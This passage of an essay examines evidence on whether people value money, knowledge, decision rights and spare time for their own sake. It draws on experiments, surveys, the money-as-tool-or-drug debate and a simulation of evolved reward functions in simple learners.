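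Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, and they report two similar ones. In the illusion of certainty, a medium such as points makes an uncertain reward look certain. Suppose a job pays 100 points for sure, but the points buy only a lottery ticket. Workers may think the reward is certain, although they could win nothing. In the illusion of linearity, a medium makes the benefits of extra work look constant when they are shrinking. If every hour pays 10 points, the tenth hour looks as worthwhile as the first, even when the first ten points buy dinner and the last ten buy a second dessert.

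These experiments show that people can lose sight of a goal while they concentrate on the means, as Simmel said, but not that anyone wanted points for their own sake. The students exchanged their points for ice cream as soon as they could, whereas a miser would have been reluctant to part with them. The students may also have inferred from the higher price that the pistachio was better, which is often a reasonable guess in a shop. To find out whether points had become an end, the researchers would have had to announce that the ice cream had run out and see who kept working.

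The experiments are therefore weak evidence that people want money for its own sake. Misers may well exist, and the behavior of the greedy participants hints that they do, but the experiments mostly show people who have not stopped to think about how much they need.

### What people will give up to decide for themselves

The right to decide is usually useful, because whoever has it can choose what suits them. An experimenter testing whether people value this right for its own sake has to subtract that benefit.

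One way to do this is to compare the same gambles with and without the right to decide. Suppose a woman can choose a project herself or let a partner choose, and the choice affects both their earnings. If she decides, she has an even chance of £20 or nothing. She says she would hand over the decision only if the partner's choice gave her an even chance of at least £24 or nothing. Later, the experimenter offers her the same two gambles with no decision attached and asks what certain sum she would accept instead of each. If she says £8 for the first and £10 for the second, she was giving up about £2 to decide herself. Her dislike of risk can't explain this, because both sums already reflect it. If the gambles also pay the partner what he would have earned, her feelings about his earnings can't explain it either.

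Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for measuring how much people value decision rights beyond what those rights bring them. They found that the large majority of their subjects valued decision rights in this way. They suggest this may explain why managers value power, why employees like jobs in which they can use their own judgement, why some people choose to work for themselves, and why organisations find it so hard to take decisions away from those who make them.

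This result is better evidence for an end than either of the money experiments, because someone who gives up money to keep a right must want something the money would not have bought. But it isn't quite a persistence test, since the right remained useful and the researchers estimated the value of that usefulness and subtracted it. The subtraction could go wrong if people value the right more when they already hold it, as they often do with other possessions. Someone might demand £2 to give up the right but refuse to pay £2 to acquire it.

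People may also bring a rule of thumb into the laboratory. In everyday life, letting somebody else decide often turns out badly, so a person who has learned to keep control may keep it even in an experiment designed to make her lose by it. As with the shopkeeper who goes on to trade shares, it is hard to tell such a rule from wanting control for itself. An experimenter could at least have the same people play many rounds and see whether they give up less to keep control as they learn how much they are losing.

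Nor does it follow that people want power over others. A person who insists on deciding may enjoy directing other people, dislike having other people direct her, or simply like making choices. An experimenter could separate these by changing who would decide otherwise and whose earnings are at stake:

| Whose earnings depend on the decision | Who or what decides if she does not | What it suggests if she gives up money to decide |
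|---|---|---|
| Only a stranger's | Dice | She wants power over others |
| Only her own | Another person | She wants to choose for herself or to be free of other people's control |
| Only her own | Dice | She wants to choose for herself |

If she gives up money in the second case but not in the third, she probably wants freedom from other people's control. The first case is harder to interpret, because she might pay to make sure that the stranger does well. The experimenter could rule this out by making every option equally good for the stranger.

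Whether people want power over others or freedom from them affects how much power they will seek. Someone who wants only to be left alone will stop seeking power once nobody can interfere with her, but someone who wants to direct others always has more people left to direct.

A later experiment gave decision rights to teams. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right much less than individuals did, and often placed no measurable value on it. This is some evidence against the idea that people want power over others, since a team in agreement controls the outcome as fully as one person would. It fits better with the idea that individuals want to make the choice themselves, which nobody in a team quite does. But teams whose members disagreed valued the right very highly, and none of the three motives clearly explains that. Perhaps arguing made them care about winning.

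There is good evidence that most people value being the one who decides, at least in laboratory games. The evidence that they want power in the ordinary sense, as a politician or tycoon might, is much weaker. Both desires may have more to do with an inherited taste for dominance than with anything people learned about the uses of power.

### Paying for news that changes nothing

Researchers can separate knowledge from its use much more cleanly. Suppose a woman has a raffle ticket. The organisers drew the winner this morning and will send out the prize tomorrow whatever she does. If she pays 50p to hear the result tonight, she only gets to know sooner. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) describe a family of such experiments, which they call non-instrumental, where participants can ask for advance information about a reward or punishment but cannot do anything with it.

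People make sacrifices to get this information. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* describes experiments in which people gave up money, made a physical effort or endured pain to learn lottery results immediately, though knowing early changed neither their chances nor their winnings. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* reports that people have risked electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity. According to *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, various mammals and birds also prefer an option that signals whether food is coming, even when they can't use the signal and sometimes when they lose a good deal by choosing it.

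*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes an experiment in which macaques chose one of three coloured targets by looking at it, and later received a big or a small drink of water. One target always led to a shape that showed which drink was coming. Another always led to a random shape that gave no information. The third led to an informative shape half the time. The monkeys strongly preferred targets that informed them more often.

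Old habits can't explain this, because the monkeys had to learn what the targets meant in the experiment itself, much as Parkinson and colleagues' rats had to learn about a new lever. The design also rules out insurance of the kind Gwern described, at least for people. Someone who knows that a lottery is a series of fair coin flips can't use the result of one flip in a later one. It's harder to be sure about monkeys, because nobody can explain the lottery to them, and knowing that a big drink is coming might help them get their mouths ready.

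The learned value of the shapes isn't enough to explain the monkeys' choices either. The shape for a big drink should acquire value, as the coin did in the earlier bread example, but the shape for a small drink should acquire little. Suppose the big drink is worth 1, the small one 0, and the two are equally common. The informative target leads half the time to a shape worth 1 and half the time to a shape worth 0, so its value is 0.5. The uninformative target leads to shapes that are each worth 0.5, so its value is also 0.5. A learner that only stored these values would have no reason to prefer either target.

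### What the news is for

Something else must make the informative target better, and one candidate is savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes that a good surprise increases this pleasure. Suppose the wait is worth 0.3 to a monkey that has learned the big drink is coming, −0.1 to one that has learned the small drink is coming, and 0 to one that doesn't know. The informative target is then worth 0.1 more on average, so the monkey will choose it even if it isn't curious.

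Kobayashi and Ravaioli found that feelings of anticipation help explain why some people want advance information more than others. Their model fitted a person's choices about both gains and losses with the same settings, which suggests that how people feel about waiting for news is a fairly stable trait.

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter describe a different motive in *Paying for confidence* (2010). Suppose a prize is in either a red box or a blue one, and a man knows that the chance it is in the red box is either 60% or 100%. He should choose red in both cases, so learning which chance is correct won't change his decision. Eliaz and Schotter found that people about to make a decision will pay for this kind of information, which tells them how likely they are to be choosing correctly. They attribute this to a "confidence effect", in which people want to rule out bad news and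 so feel surer of what they were going to do anyway.

If a man pays for information only to feel confident or to enjoy looking forward to a prize, he is using it as a means to a feeling. The same objection came up with the rats that worked for a cue, and here too it would leave only feelings as ends. But these explanations still matter because they predict that people will want some information and avoid the rest, whereas someone who wanted knowledge for its own sake should want bad news too.

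People often do not want knowledge even when it is useful, let alone when it isn't. Golman and Loewenstein point out that many people decline free medical tests, even when they need only tick a box while giving a blood sample and the result could help them decide whether to get treatment. *The demand for and avoidance of information* suggests that this is because finding something out for certain affects people's feelings more than suspecting it does. They therefore seek information about questions they like to think about and avoid information about questions they don't.

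Not all curiosity can be reduced to this. *The demand for and avoidance of information* also describes curiosity as a basic desire to fill "information gaps", which are specific unanswered questions that have caught someone's attention. This desire would explain why some people pay for the answer to a trivia question when nothing pleasant or unpleasant depends on it. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* gives the example of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which has sold more than 10 million copies, although hardly any of its buyers will ever need a unified theory of physics. Some may have bought it to have something to talk about, but that probably doesn't explain all the sales.

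If people want information because it fills gaps in what they know, they should pay more for it when they are more uncertain. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports that people would pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about a reward of uncertain size, and that every monkey would also give up more for information when the outcome was uncertain. These results support the idea that information is rewarding because it reduces uncertainty.

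But people would also pay 0.72 cents for information about a reward when they already knew what it would be, so only 0.34 of the 1.06 cents, about a third, depended on there being something to find out. They may have been used to choosing the informative option, or may have liked the idea of being told. Either way, the 1.06 cents alone would greatly overstate how much they wanted the knowledge. Experimenters who find that people pay for useless information should therefore always check what they pay when there is nothing to learn.

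The review *To know or not to know?* cites brain recordings as further support for treating information as a reward. In people and macaques, certain midbrain dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information. Monkeys, like people, also value information more when it comes earlier. The recordings show that the brain handles information somewhat as it handles food, but these neurons also respond to cues that have merely been paired with food, so their activity can't show whether information is valued as an end or as a means. The preference for earlier information is ambiguous too, because getting it earlier both satisfies a monkey's curiosity sooner and gives the monkey longer to look forward to its drink.

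### Which case is strongest?

The evidence for wanting something beyond its use is best for knowledge. In many experiments with several species, learners give up something for information that they know, or have had every chance to learn, they cannot use. Their desire is narrower than a desire for knowledge in general, though. People will pay to hear about their own lottery ticket but refuse to hear about their own blood test, and the information in these experiments usually concerns a single outcome. If a person wants such information because knowledge is useful in general, the desire must have spread from useful knowledge to knowledge that isn't useful.

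The evidence for power is good but narrower, because it shows that people want to make decisions but not that they want to control others. The evidence for money is the weakest, although Mill and Simmel both treated money as the plainest example of a means that had become an end. It is weak partly because money is hard to test. An experimenter can make information useless by choosing a lottery that nobody can influence, and she can calculate how much a decision is worth as a means and subtract that amount. She can't easily do either with money, as the example of the dying miser showed, so researchers have used chocolates and points instead. Chocolates have one use, and the points in the ice-cream experiment had two, so these studies don't test the breadth hypothesis, which is about money's usefulness for almost everything.

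## Which widely useful things do people not want for their own sake?

Breathable air is useful for even more ends than money is, because a person has to be alive to pursue almost any of them, yet hardly anybody values air for itself. Electricity, roads and spare time are also widely useful, and hardly anybody seems to value them for themselves either. If being widely useful turns means into ends, it is unclear why some people love money but not these things.

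The table below sorts some examples by how many ends they serve and whether anybody wants them for their own sake. Its experiments were described earlier. The other entries, such as stamp collecting, rely mostly on common observation, which is weaker evidence than a persistence test.

| | An end for at least some people | Rarely or never an end |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for many ends | Knowledge and the right to decide (experiments); money (common observation, with weak support from experiments) | Spare time (surveys and common observation); breathable air, electricity, roads and keys (common observation) |
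| Useful for few ends | A cue for sugar water, among rats, and plastic discs, among young children (experiments); stamps and sailing (common observation) | A lever that earns a nutritional drink, among mice (experiment); train tickets and tin openers (common observation) |

Keys are in the top row only because the table counts them all together. A single key usually opens one door, just as a single fact is useful for few ends.

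The examples in the top right-hand cell don't refute the breadth hypothesis, which is only about likelihood. Nobody has counted how many broad and narrow means have become ends, but suppose 5 of 50 broad means had, and 100 of 10,000 narrow ones. A broad means would then be ten times as likely as a narrow one to have become an end, even though 45 broad means had not and the narrow means that had become ends outnumbered the broad ones by twenty to one.

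But people don't want air or electricity for their own sake, so being useful for almost everything is not enough to turn a means into an end. Money must differ from them in some other way, and that difference might explain the love of money on its own. After all, people come to love stamps, and Allport's sailor longed for the sea, though neither stamps nor the sea is useful for much.

### A supply that never fails

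One difference between money and air is that money runs out. This matters if people learn to value a means through the credit assignment described earlier, because a learner that already expects a reward has no prediction error to learn from.

The small model of breadth used a rule that Rescorla and another psychologist, Allan Wagner, proposed for animal learning. Under this rule, the learner makes one prediction from all the weights present and corrects them together.

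The rule explains blocking, a result discovered by the psychologist Leon Kamin. An animal first learns that a light comes with food, and then the light and a tone appear together, again with food. The animal later hardly responds to the tone alone, although food has come with it every time. Suppose the food has a value of 1 and each correction is half the error. After five trials with the light alone, the light's weight is 0.97. When the tone is added, the error is only 0.03, so the tone gains a weight of about 0.02 and learning stops. If the light and tone had appeared together from the start, each would have gained 0.50.

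Air predicts reward even less well than the tone, because it is present whether or not a reward comes. Suppose a learner goes to a bakery, alternately with and without a coin, and gets bread only when it has the coin. It breathes on every trip. All weights start at zero, and corrections are again half the error.

| Trip | Coin? | Bread? | Weight of air afterwards | Weight of the coin afterwards |
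|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | No | No | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 6 | No | No | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| After many trips | | | 0 | 1.00 |

The learner needed both air and the coin to get the bread, but it attributes the bread only to the coin. To learn what air is worth, it would have to make some trips without any. The same is largely true of electricity and roads wherever they are reliable. Someone whose power never fails learns that the switch turns on the lamp, but has no occasion to learn about the supply behind it.

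This explains well why people seldom think about such things, but it doesn't fully explain ends. Adults know they need air, so the rule can only apply to the stored values that guide people when they aren't thinking. A high weight also doesn't by itself make something an end.

The explanation also implies that someone who has had plenty of money all her life should be less inclined to love it for itself than someone who was once poor, because money has been almost as constant for her as air. That may be true, but it would be hard to confirm, because people who have been poor also have more reason to save as a precaution.

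Above all, surprise can't explain the case of spare time, which most workers lose every Monday morning and get back on Friday evening.

### What people give up for time

People want more time, but when Hershfield, Mogilner and Barnea (2016), in *People Who Choose Time Over Money Are Happier*, asked 4,415 American adults whether they wanted more time or more money, 64% chose money. The only group in which most people chose time was 429 people waiting for trains in a big East Coast city, where 55% did. They had higher incomes and worked longer hours than the other groups.

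Participants also rated how much time and money they had, from −5 (very little) to 5 (lots). Those who chose money felt they had a fair amount of time (1.83 on average) but were short of money (−2.07). Those who chose time felt slightly short of both (−0.47 for time and −0.37 for money). So people tended to choose money when they were short of it, as one would expect if they treated time and money as means.

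The participants' reasons also suggest that they wanted time or money for what they could do with it. One worked 50 hours a week, commuted for two hours a day and wanted to see more of the family. Others wanted to read, finish artistic projects or keep up with the housework. However, the researchers sorted the answers only by whether people mentioned lacking the resource or how they would spend it, whether they would spend it on needs or wants, and whether they would spend it on themselves or others. None of these categories would have identified anyone who wanted time or money for its own sake.

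*Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) analyses a German survey that asked people how many hours they would like to work and reminded them that their income would change with their hours. In 2019, full-time employees worked 42.74 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.48, so they were willing to give up about 12% of their pay for five more free hours a week. More than two thirds wanted shorter hours, and those who worked 50 hours or more wanted to cut at least ten.

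Results from other surveys are quite different. In Britain, 35–40% of full-time employees wanted to work less. In the United States, in April 2024, slightly more than 20% wanted to work less and over 40% wanted to work more. In another large German survey, about 90% wanted no change. Jarosch and colleagues suspect this is because respondents were not told to imagine being free to choose their hours, so some may have thought the question was whether they were actually trying to change them.

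Many people would pay for free time, so they clearly value it, even though they don't love it as misers love money. But nobody seems to want time with nothing to do in it. A traveller stuck at an airport for six hours has the free time that many busy people say they want, and she will probably complain. Time therefore fails a rough persistence test, which is whether people still want a thing when they have no use for it. A miser would not complain about being given money he had no plans to spend.

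Time may be a strange sort of means, though, because an hour spent gardening is part of the gardening, unlike the money someone spends on bread, which is gone once she has the bread. Someone who loves lazy Sundays may not distinguish the time from the laziness, and it would be pedantic to insist that she wants only one of them.

People can also buy time by paying somebody to clean or cook. Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Buying time promotes happiness*, found that 28.2% of 4,469 people did so each month, spending an average of $147.95. When the researchers asked 98 working adults how they would spend an unexpected $40, only 2% named something that would save them time, according to UBC Psychology's *New research*. Almost half of 850 millionaires paid nobody to do tasks they disliked. Yet in a field experiment by Whillans and colleagues, working adults were happier after spending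 money on saving time than after spending it on a material purchase.

A millionaire who hates cleaning but won't pay a cleaner behaves as if he valued the money for more than what it buys. This is suggestive, and it comes from real life rather than a game with chocolates. But he may dislike having a stranger in the house, think it lazy to pay for something he could do himself, or never have thought of hiring one, like the people who earned too many jokes. Dutch millionaires also spend as much time working as the general population, as Smeets, Whillans and colleagues found in *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires*. Many of them may like their jobs, though.

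### Storing and counting

Nobody can hoard time the way a miser hoards money, because time can't be saved. *Spending time vs money* (2012) describes money as easy to exchange and save, and time as perishable. According to *Using the notion of 'accounting periods' for time as well as money* (2010), Robin Soster, Ashwani Monga and William Bearden argue that people keep track of what they have spent for longer when they spend money than when they spend time. Their reason is that someone who spends too much money today can make up for it by spending less tomorrow, but she can't save a spare hour for tomorrow.

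Time is also harder to add up than money. *Spending time vs money* notes that the next best use of a dollar stays much the same from one situation to another, but the value of time depends on the situation. An hour on a sunny Saturday is worth much more than an hour awake at three in the morning, so a total of free hours would not mean very much. A bank balance is a more meaningful total, and it can grow without limit.

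The reason people don't want keys for their own sake is different. Keys are easy to count and keep, but ten copies of a key are hardly more useful than two because they all open the same door, whereas ten banknotes buy ten times as much as one. Something is worth accumulating only if having more of it is better.

Some experiments have tested whether people keep accounts of time as they do of money, and the evidence is mixed. The experiments look at sunk costs, meaning money or time that people can't get back but that still influences what they do, as when someone drives through a snowstorm to a concert because the ticket was expensive. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that spent time influenced people much less than spent money, and that encouraging people to account for time as they do for money made its influence stronger.

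Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 Americans. In one, they again found a difference between time and money, but a smaller one. In another, Soman had found almost no effect of time (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they found 0.32, slightly more than the 0.23 for money. They also found no support for the claim that accounting for time like money strengthens the effect. People may therefore be better at keeping accounts of time than Soman thought. But his results were about regret over what is gone, and someone could keep careful track of wasted hours without having any way to save the rest for later.

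The chocolate experiment may be the better evidence that counting matters. If people kept pressing the button because the number of chocolates was growing, then a count can make people accumulate something even if it isn't widely useful, though they probably wanted the number only weakly for its own sake.

### Having more than other people

A person can also compare his money with his neighbour's, which he can't easily do with air. *Wealth, Warmth, and Well-Being* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) examines when people's happiness depends on such comparisons. Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Deal on Happiness?* describes Hsee and colleagues' interviews in 31 Chinese cities about how warm people's homes were in winter and how much their jewellery was worth.

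People were happier with warmer rooms, both within a city and between cities. Their happiness with jewellery depended much more on context. People can tell that a room is warm without comparing it to another, but they may have little idea whether a necklace is impressive until they see what others are wearing.

If people judge money more as they judge jewellery, by comparing what they have with what others have, than as they judge warmth, they may never feel they have enough, because somebody else usually has more. This could explain why some rich people keep earning long after they have run out of things to buy. Money would also differ from air, electricity and roads, which are harder to compare because people in the same town mostly share them or use them out of one another's sight.

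But if people want money in order to be ahead of others, it looks like a means again. A man who wants a bigger fortune than his brother may be using money to outrank him. He would pass a careless persistence test, since he still wants more when he has nothing left to buy. The case of the dying miser would need a further condition, that nobody will ever learn how much he had, and even then he might enjoy knowing it himself. An experimenter could separate the two motives by telling people that everyone else will receive the same extra amount. Someone who wants only to be ahead should lose interest, while someone who loves money for itself should want it as much as before.

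Comparison is therefore more an alternative to the breadth hypothesis than an addition to it. Money's ability to buy almost anything may make it a convenient measure of success, but people also compete over stamps, which can't buy anything.

### A narrower hypothesis

One could amend the breadth hypothesis to cover these cases, so that it predicts a means is especially likely to become an end if it is useful for almost everything, sometimes runs short, and comes in an amount its owner can see and store. The next table rates some of the earlier examples on these conditions and on ease of comparison. The ratings are rough judgements about life in a rich country.

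| | Useful for many ends? | Sometimes runs short? | Visible, storable amount? | Easy to compare? | An end for some people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Breathable air | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Electricity | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Roads | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Rarely |
| Spare time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
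| The right to decide | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stamps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sailing | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

The amended hypothesis is right about the first five, but this is weak evidence because it was devised to fit them. If each thing had or lacked a property at random, with equal odds, the chance that money had it and the other four broad things did not would be 1 in 32. Someone who tried ten unrelated properties would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one that fitted. Combining properties, as the amended hypothesis does, makes a fit even easier to find.

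The amendment also does badly on knowledge and the right to decide, the two broad means with the best evidence behind them. People can store knowledge but don't have a balance of it, and the right to decide is not a quantity. At best, then, the amendment applies only to things people accumulate, and something else makes people curious or unwilling to let others choose for them. That could be uniqueness, which the fusion theory emphasises, or an inherited liking.

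Stamps pose the opposite problem. They have every property in the table except breadth, so perhaps money would attract misers even if it bought only a few things. Running short seems to matter in nearly every case, but it rules out very little, since train tickets run short too.

A fairer test would use cases that played no part in forming the hypothesis, such as scuba diving. Divers have a scarce supply of air, which they carry in a cylinder and watch on a gauge. Some are proud of coming up with plenty left, but they seem to be proud of their skill, and it would be odd to keep the leftover air. This is only slight evidence against the amended hypothesis, because the air is scarce for less than an hour and a refill is cheap.

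Home batteries are more promising. A household with a battery can store electricity and see on a phone how much it has. If the amended hypothesis is right, some owners should become reluctant to use their stored electricity even when they have no reason to keep it. Suppose an installer is coming in the morning to swap the battery for a full one and will pay nothing for any charge left in the old one. An owner who values electricity only as a means will run the battery down overnight, while one who has come to value the stored charge for its own sake will buy power from the grid instead. A pilot study would have to rule out worry about a power cut as the reason.

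Neither case would show whether breadth contributes anything. Testing that needs an experiment that varies breadth and storage separately. Researchers could pay students in vouchers for a few months. Some students' vouchers would buy only coffee, and others' would buy ten kinds of thing. Half of each group could save their vouchers and see the total on their phones, and the other half would have to spend each voucher the day they earned it. All the students would receive the same number of vouchers and sometimes run out.

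The researchers would then announce that the vouchers no longer bought anything, and offer a new task that still earned vouchers. If breadth alone matters, both groups with broad vouchers should do more of the task than those with coffee vouchers. If storing and counting matter instead, the students who had been able to save should do more, whatever their vouchers used to buy. Under the amended hypothesis, the students with broad vouchers they could save should do the most, by more than the separate effects of breadth and saving combined.

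## Are these desires learned in a lifetime or inherited?

Nobody is born wanting vouchers, so the students in that experiment would have to learn to love them. People may not have to learn to want knowledge or power, because both helped our ancestors nearly everywhere they lived, and natural selection may have favoured people who wanted them from the start. The broad usefulness of knowledge and power would then still explain why they are ends, but through selection over many generations, so people today could want them without first finding them useful.

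A learned desire should appear only after the means has brought rewards, and should weaken when the rewards stop, as the pigeons' interest in tokens did. An inherited desire can appear before a person or animal has had any use for the thing, and should survive without further rewards. It should also be common across cultures and, probably, in related species.

### Curiosity and rank

On these criteria, curiosity looks inherited. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, contrasts this view with the psychologist Clark Hull's older theory, which traced all behaviour to basic needs such as hunger and to whatever an animal has learned to connect with satisfying them. On Hull's theory, a baby might become curious because looking around had often led to milk. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Hungry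 rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

Singh and colleagues add that exploring keeps its appeal without further basic rewards, whereas a learned reward loses it. This is weaker evidence than the behaviour of babies, because outside the laboratory exploring continues to lead to basic rewards. Still, the case for inheritance is good, and it fits the finding that several species like to get advance information they can't use. Knowledge therefore has the best claim to be an end, but the desire for it is poor evidence that people turn means into ends during their own lives. Experience may only determine what they are curious about.

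*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces the desire for power to competition over scarce resources. Many social animals form hierarchies in which the strongest eats first, and Heylighen thinks the same instinct explains why people compete for wealth, power and status. Primates are among these animals, so the human desire for rank is probably older than humanity. But this explains a desire for power over others better than it explains Bartling and colleagues' finding that people give up money to make their own decisions, since someone can want to choose their own project without wanting to outrank anybody.

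### Money as a tool or a drug

Nobody can have inherited a desire for money as such. In *Money as tool, money as drug*, the psychologists Lea and Webley (2006) note that most strong human motives have an obvious survival value and counterparts in other animals, but the desire for money has neither. Money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a special desire for it. People from societies without money also quickly start using it when they move to one that has it.

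The desire for money is also strong. Lea and Webley cite a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could, which was about 45 seconds. With strong urging, and in some cases hypnosis, they lasted about 75 seconds. When the experimenter held out a $5 bill (worth around $30 in 2006) and promised it to anyone who beat his own record, they averaged 110 seconds.

Lea and Webley compare two explanations of why people want money. On the tool theory, people want it only for what it buys, so it is purely a means. On the drug theory, money triggers an older desire without meeting the need behind it, as saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. Male grayling butterflies similarly chase cardboard discs that look enough like females. Lea and Webley think money affects people through their understanding, as an erotic story does, and they conclude that it is both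 a tool and a drug.

The drug theory covers any account on which money motivates people apart from its usefulness, so it doesn't require an inherited desire. It includes Skinner's and Allport's theories, for example, in which the desire for money develops within one person's life. So evidence against the tool theory doesn't show whether the appeal that money's usefulness doesn't explain is learned or inherited.

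Simmel's account implies that withdrawn banknotes would lose their appeal at once, while Skinner's implies that they would lose it gradually. Lea and Webley report that people lose interest very quickly in currencies that lose their value, though there are many anecdotes of people hanging on to old or foreign money. This mostly favours Simmel, especially as some of those people may just like souvenirs. In Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation, people lost interest in acquiring local money but still wanted dollars. Dollars could buy things, though, so wanting them doesn't show a love of money for itself.

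Their other evidence is that money has odd effects on people. After a decade of rapid inflation, British people remembered the old coins as larger than identical coins with decimal names. Young British adults thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers, although a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wanted. A simple tool theory doesn't predict either result, but neither suggests that money is an end. People can misremember the size of a coin without valuing money for its own sake, and a son may avoid giving his mother cash because he knows it would offend her.

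Brain scans don't settle the matter either. Lea and Webley describe a study by McClure and colleagues in which immediate payments activated brain areas associated with immediate rewards, although the payments were tokens for an online bookshop and the books took days to arrive. They argue that if the tokens were merely a tool, the brain should have responded as it does to a delayed reward. But in the earlier bread example, the learner's value estimate rises as soon as it has the coin, before it has any bread. A brain that learned this way would respond to the token at once even if it valued the token only as a means.

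In a commentary published with the article, Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe point out that expecting money activates the same dopamine pathways as drugs and other rewards. Either theory would lead us to expect this overlap, as with the brain recordings in the curiosity studies. Scans of people before and after they first learned to use money would be more informative.

### Which older desires?

Lea and Webley suggest that the desire for money draws on two inherited desires. One is a liking for trade, which they trace to the habit of helping unrelated individuals who may later return the favour. The other is the pleasure children take in playing with small objects. They call this the most speculative part of their argument. A liking for trade should make people enjoy earning and spending, but it does not easily explain misers, who trade as little as they can.

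Two of the commentators, David Booth and Paul Bouissac, propose hoarding instead. Many species store far more food than they immediately need, and laboratory rats will even hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cites research on compulsive collectors with damage to the middle of the prefrontal cortex, which seems to show that our genes do not specify what we collect. An inherited desire to hoard would explain misers well, and stamp collectors too. Because stored food rots and takes up space, the desire to hoard it may never have needed a strict limit, but a bank balance can grow for ever.

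If hoarding is the whole explanation, the breadth hypothesis is wrong about money. Joseph Agassi's view is more favorable to the hypothesis. He argues that people want the options money gives them, and that the desire for as many options as possible is older than money. If so, people inherit a liking for widely useful things and learn that money is one of them. This is close to Simmel's view that misers enjoy the power of unspent money. Similarly, Ralf-Peter Behrendt argues that people inherit a desire for rank and that modern societies have made money a sign of rank. For both Agassi and Behrendt, money remains a means to an end that people did not have to learn to want.

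George Ainslie thinks no particular instinct is needed to explain the desire for money. People get most excited about prizes that are hard to win, and money's many uses make it a prize that everybody competes for, unlike points in a game. He notes that a predictable income stops being exciting even though it buys as much as before, which fits the earlier point that a learner stops learning from rewards it fully expects. On his account, money's many uses help make it exciting, but only when it is hard to get.

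Russell Belk rejects the search for biological roots and argues that people learn to want money as they learn manners. Lea and Webley reply that, if so, people should either care much less about money or have much better manners. They add that societies probably invented money independently fewer than twenty times, that it spread from those societies to most others, and that no society is known to have given it up. They take this as a sign that money suits human nature. But societies would also adopt and keep money if it were only a very useful tool, so this argument does little to show that it is more than a tool.

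Money is therefore a less clear example of a desire learned within a lifetime than its short history suggests. People learn that money is worth having, but they may be learning only that it satisfies a desire they already had.

### Which desires are worth inheriting?

Computer simulations can show why evolution would turn a means into an end. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, imagine a learner that inherits a reward function and then learns from it for the rest of its life. The best reward function is the one that maximises

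E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life, meaning everything that happens to a learner with that reward function in a randomly chosen environment. F(h) is the learner's fitness, a score that stands for reproductive success, and E is the average over environments. The learner receives no information about its fitness and learns only from its rewards.

In their experiment, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares with some walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these corners changed from one life to the next. Eating kept the learner from being hungry for one step, which added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty learner could not eat. After a drink, it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

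The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the learner only for not being hungry seems the obvious choice, since only that counted towards fitness, but it did very badly. This was the best reward function they found:

| State of the learner | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
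| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry learner therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. The odd bonus for being thirsty after a meal matters little, because the learner was almost always hungry. Some functions that ignored thirst penalised hunger, and these did better than the obvious choice, but every function that beat the best of them penalised thirst.

The penalty probably helps because the connection between drinking and eating is hard to learn. If the walk from the water to the food takes ten steps, the learner has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of arriving still able to eat. When it does eat, it has to link the meal to a drink it took ten steps earlier. With a penalty for thirst, drinking brings an immediate benefit. The learning method would find the best behaviour without the penalty if it had unlimited time, but the penalty speeds up learning for a learner with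 a limited life.

The reward for a means also has to be the right size. Under some reward functions, the learner spent much more time not thirsty but had lower fitness, because not being thirsty was so rewarding that it neglected to eat. Skinner's starving miser has a similar problem. Natural selection should remove such excesses over many generations, but it has had little time to do so with money.

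Water has become an end for this learner, and a variation on the experiment would show it. Suppose the rules changed so that a thirsty learner could eat. A learner that had come to value water only because it led to food would gradually stop drinking. One with the inherited penalty would keep drinking for life, and would learn a new way to get water if the old one stopped working, so it would pass both the persistence test and the new-action test.

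Singh and colleagues expect evolution to build in what is the same in every environment, such as the need for water, and to leave what varies, such as where to find water, to learning. This is a version of the breadth hypothesis that uses Rigoli's kind of breadth, because water helped with only one end, eating, but did so in every environment.

However, such a search gives no special weight to how widely a means is useful, because it maximises average fitness. Suppose a built-in desire for some means gains a learner 100 meals in environments where the means is useful, but makes it lose 20 meals elsewhere by wasting its time. The desire is worth inheriting if the means is useful in more than a sixth of environments. If it gained 1,000 meals, 2% would be enough. Evolution could therefore build in a desire for something rarely useful but occasionally vital, and leave out a desire for something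 useful everywhere if every individual quickly learns its value.

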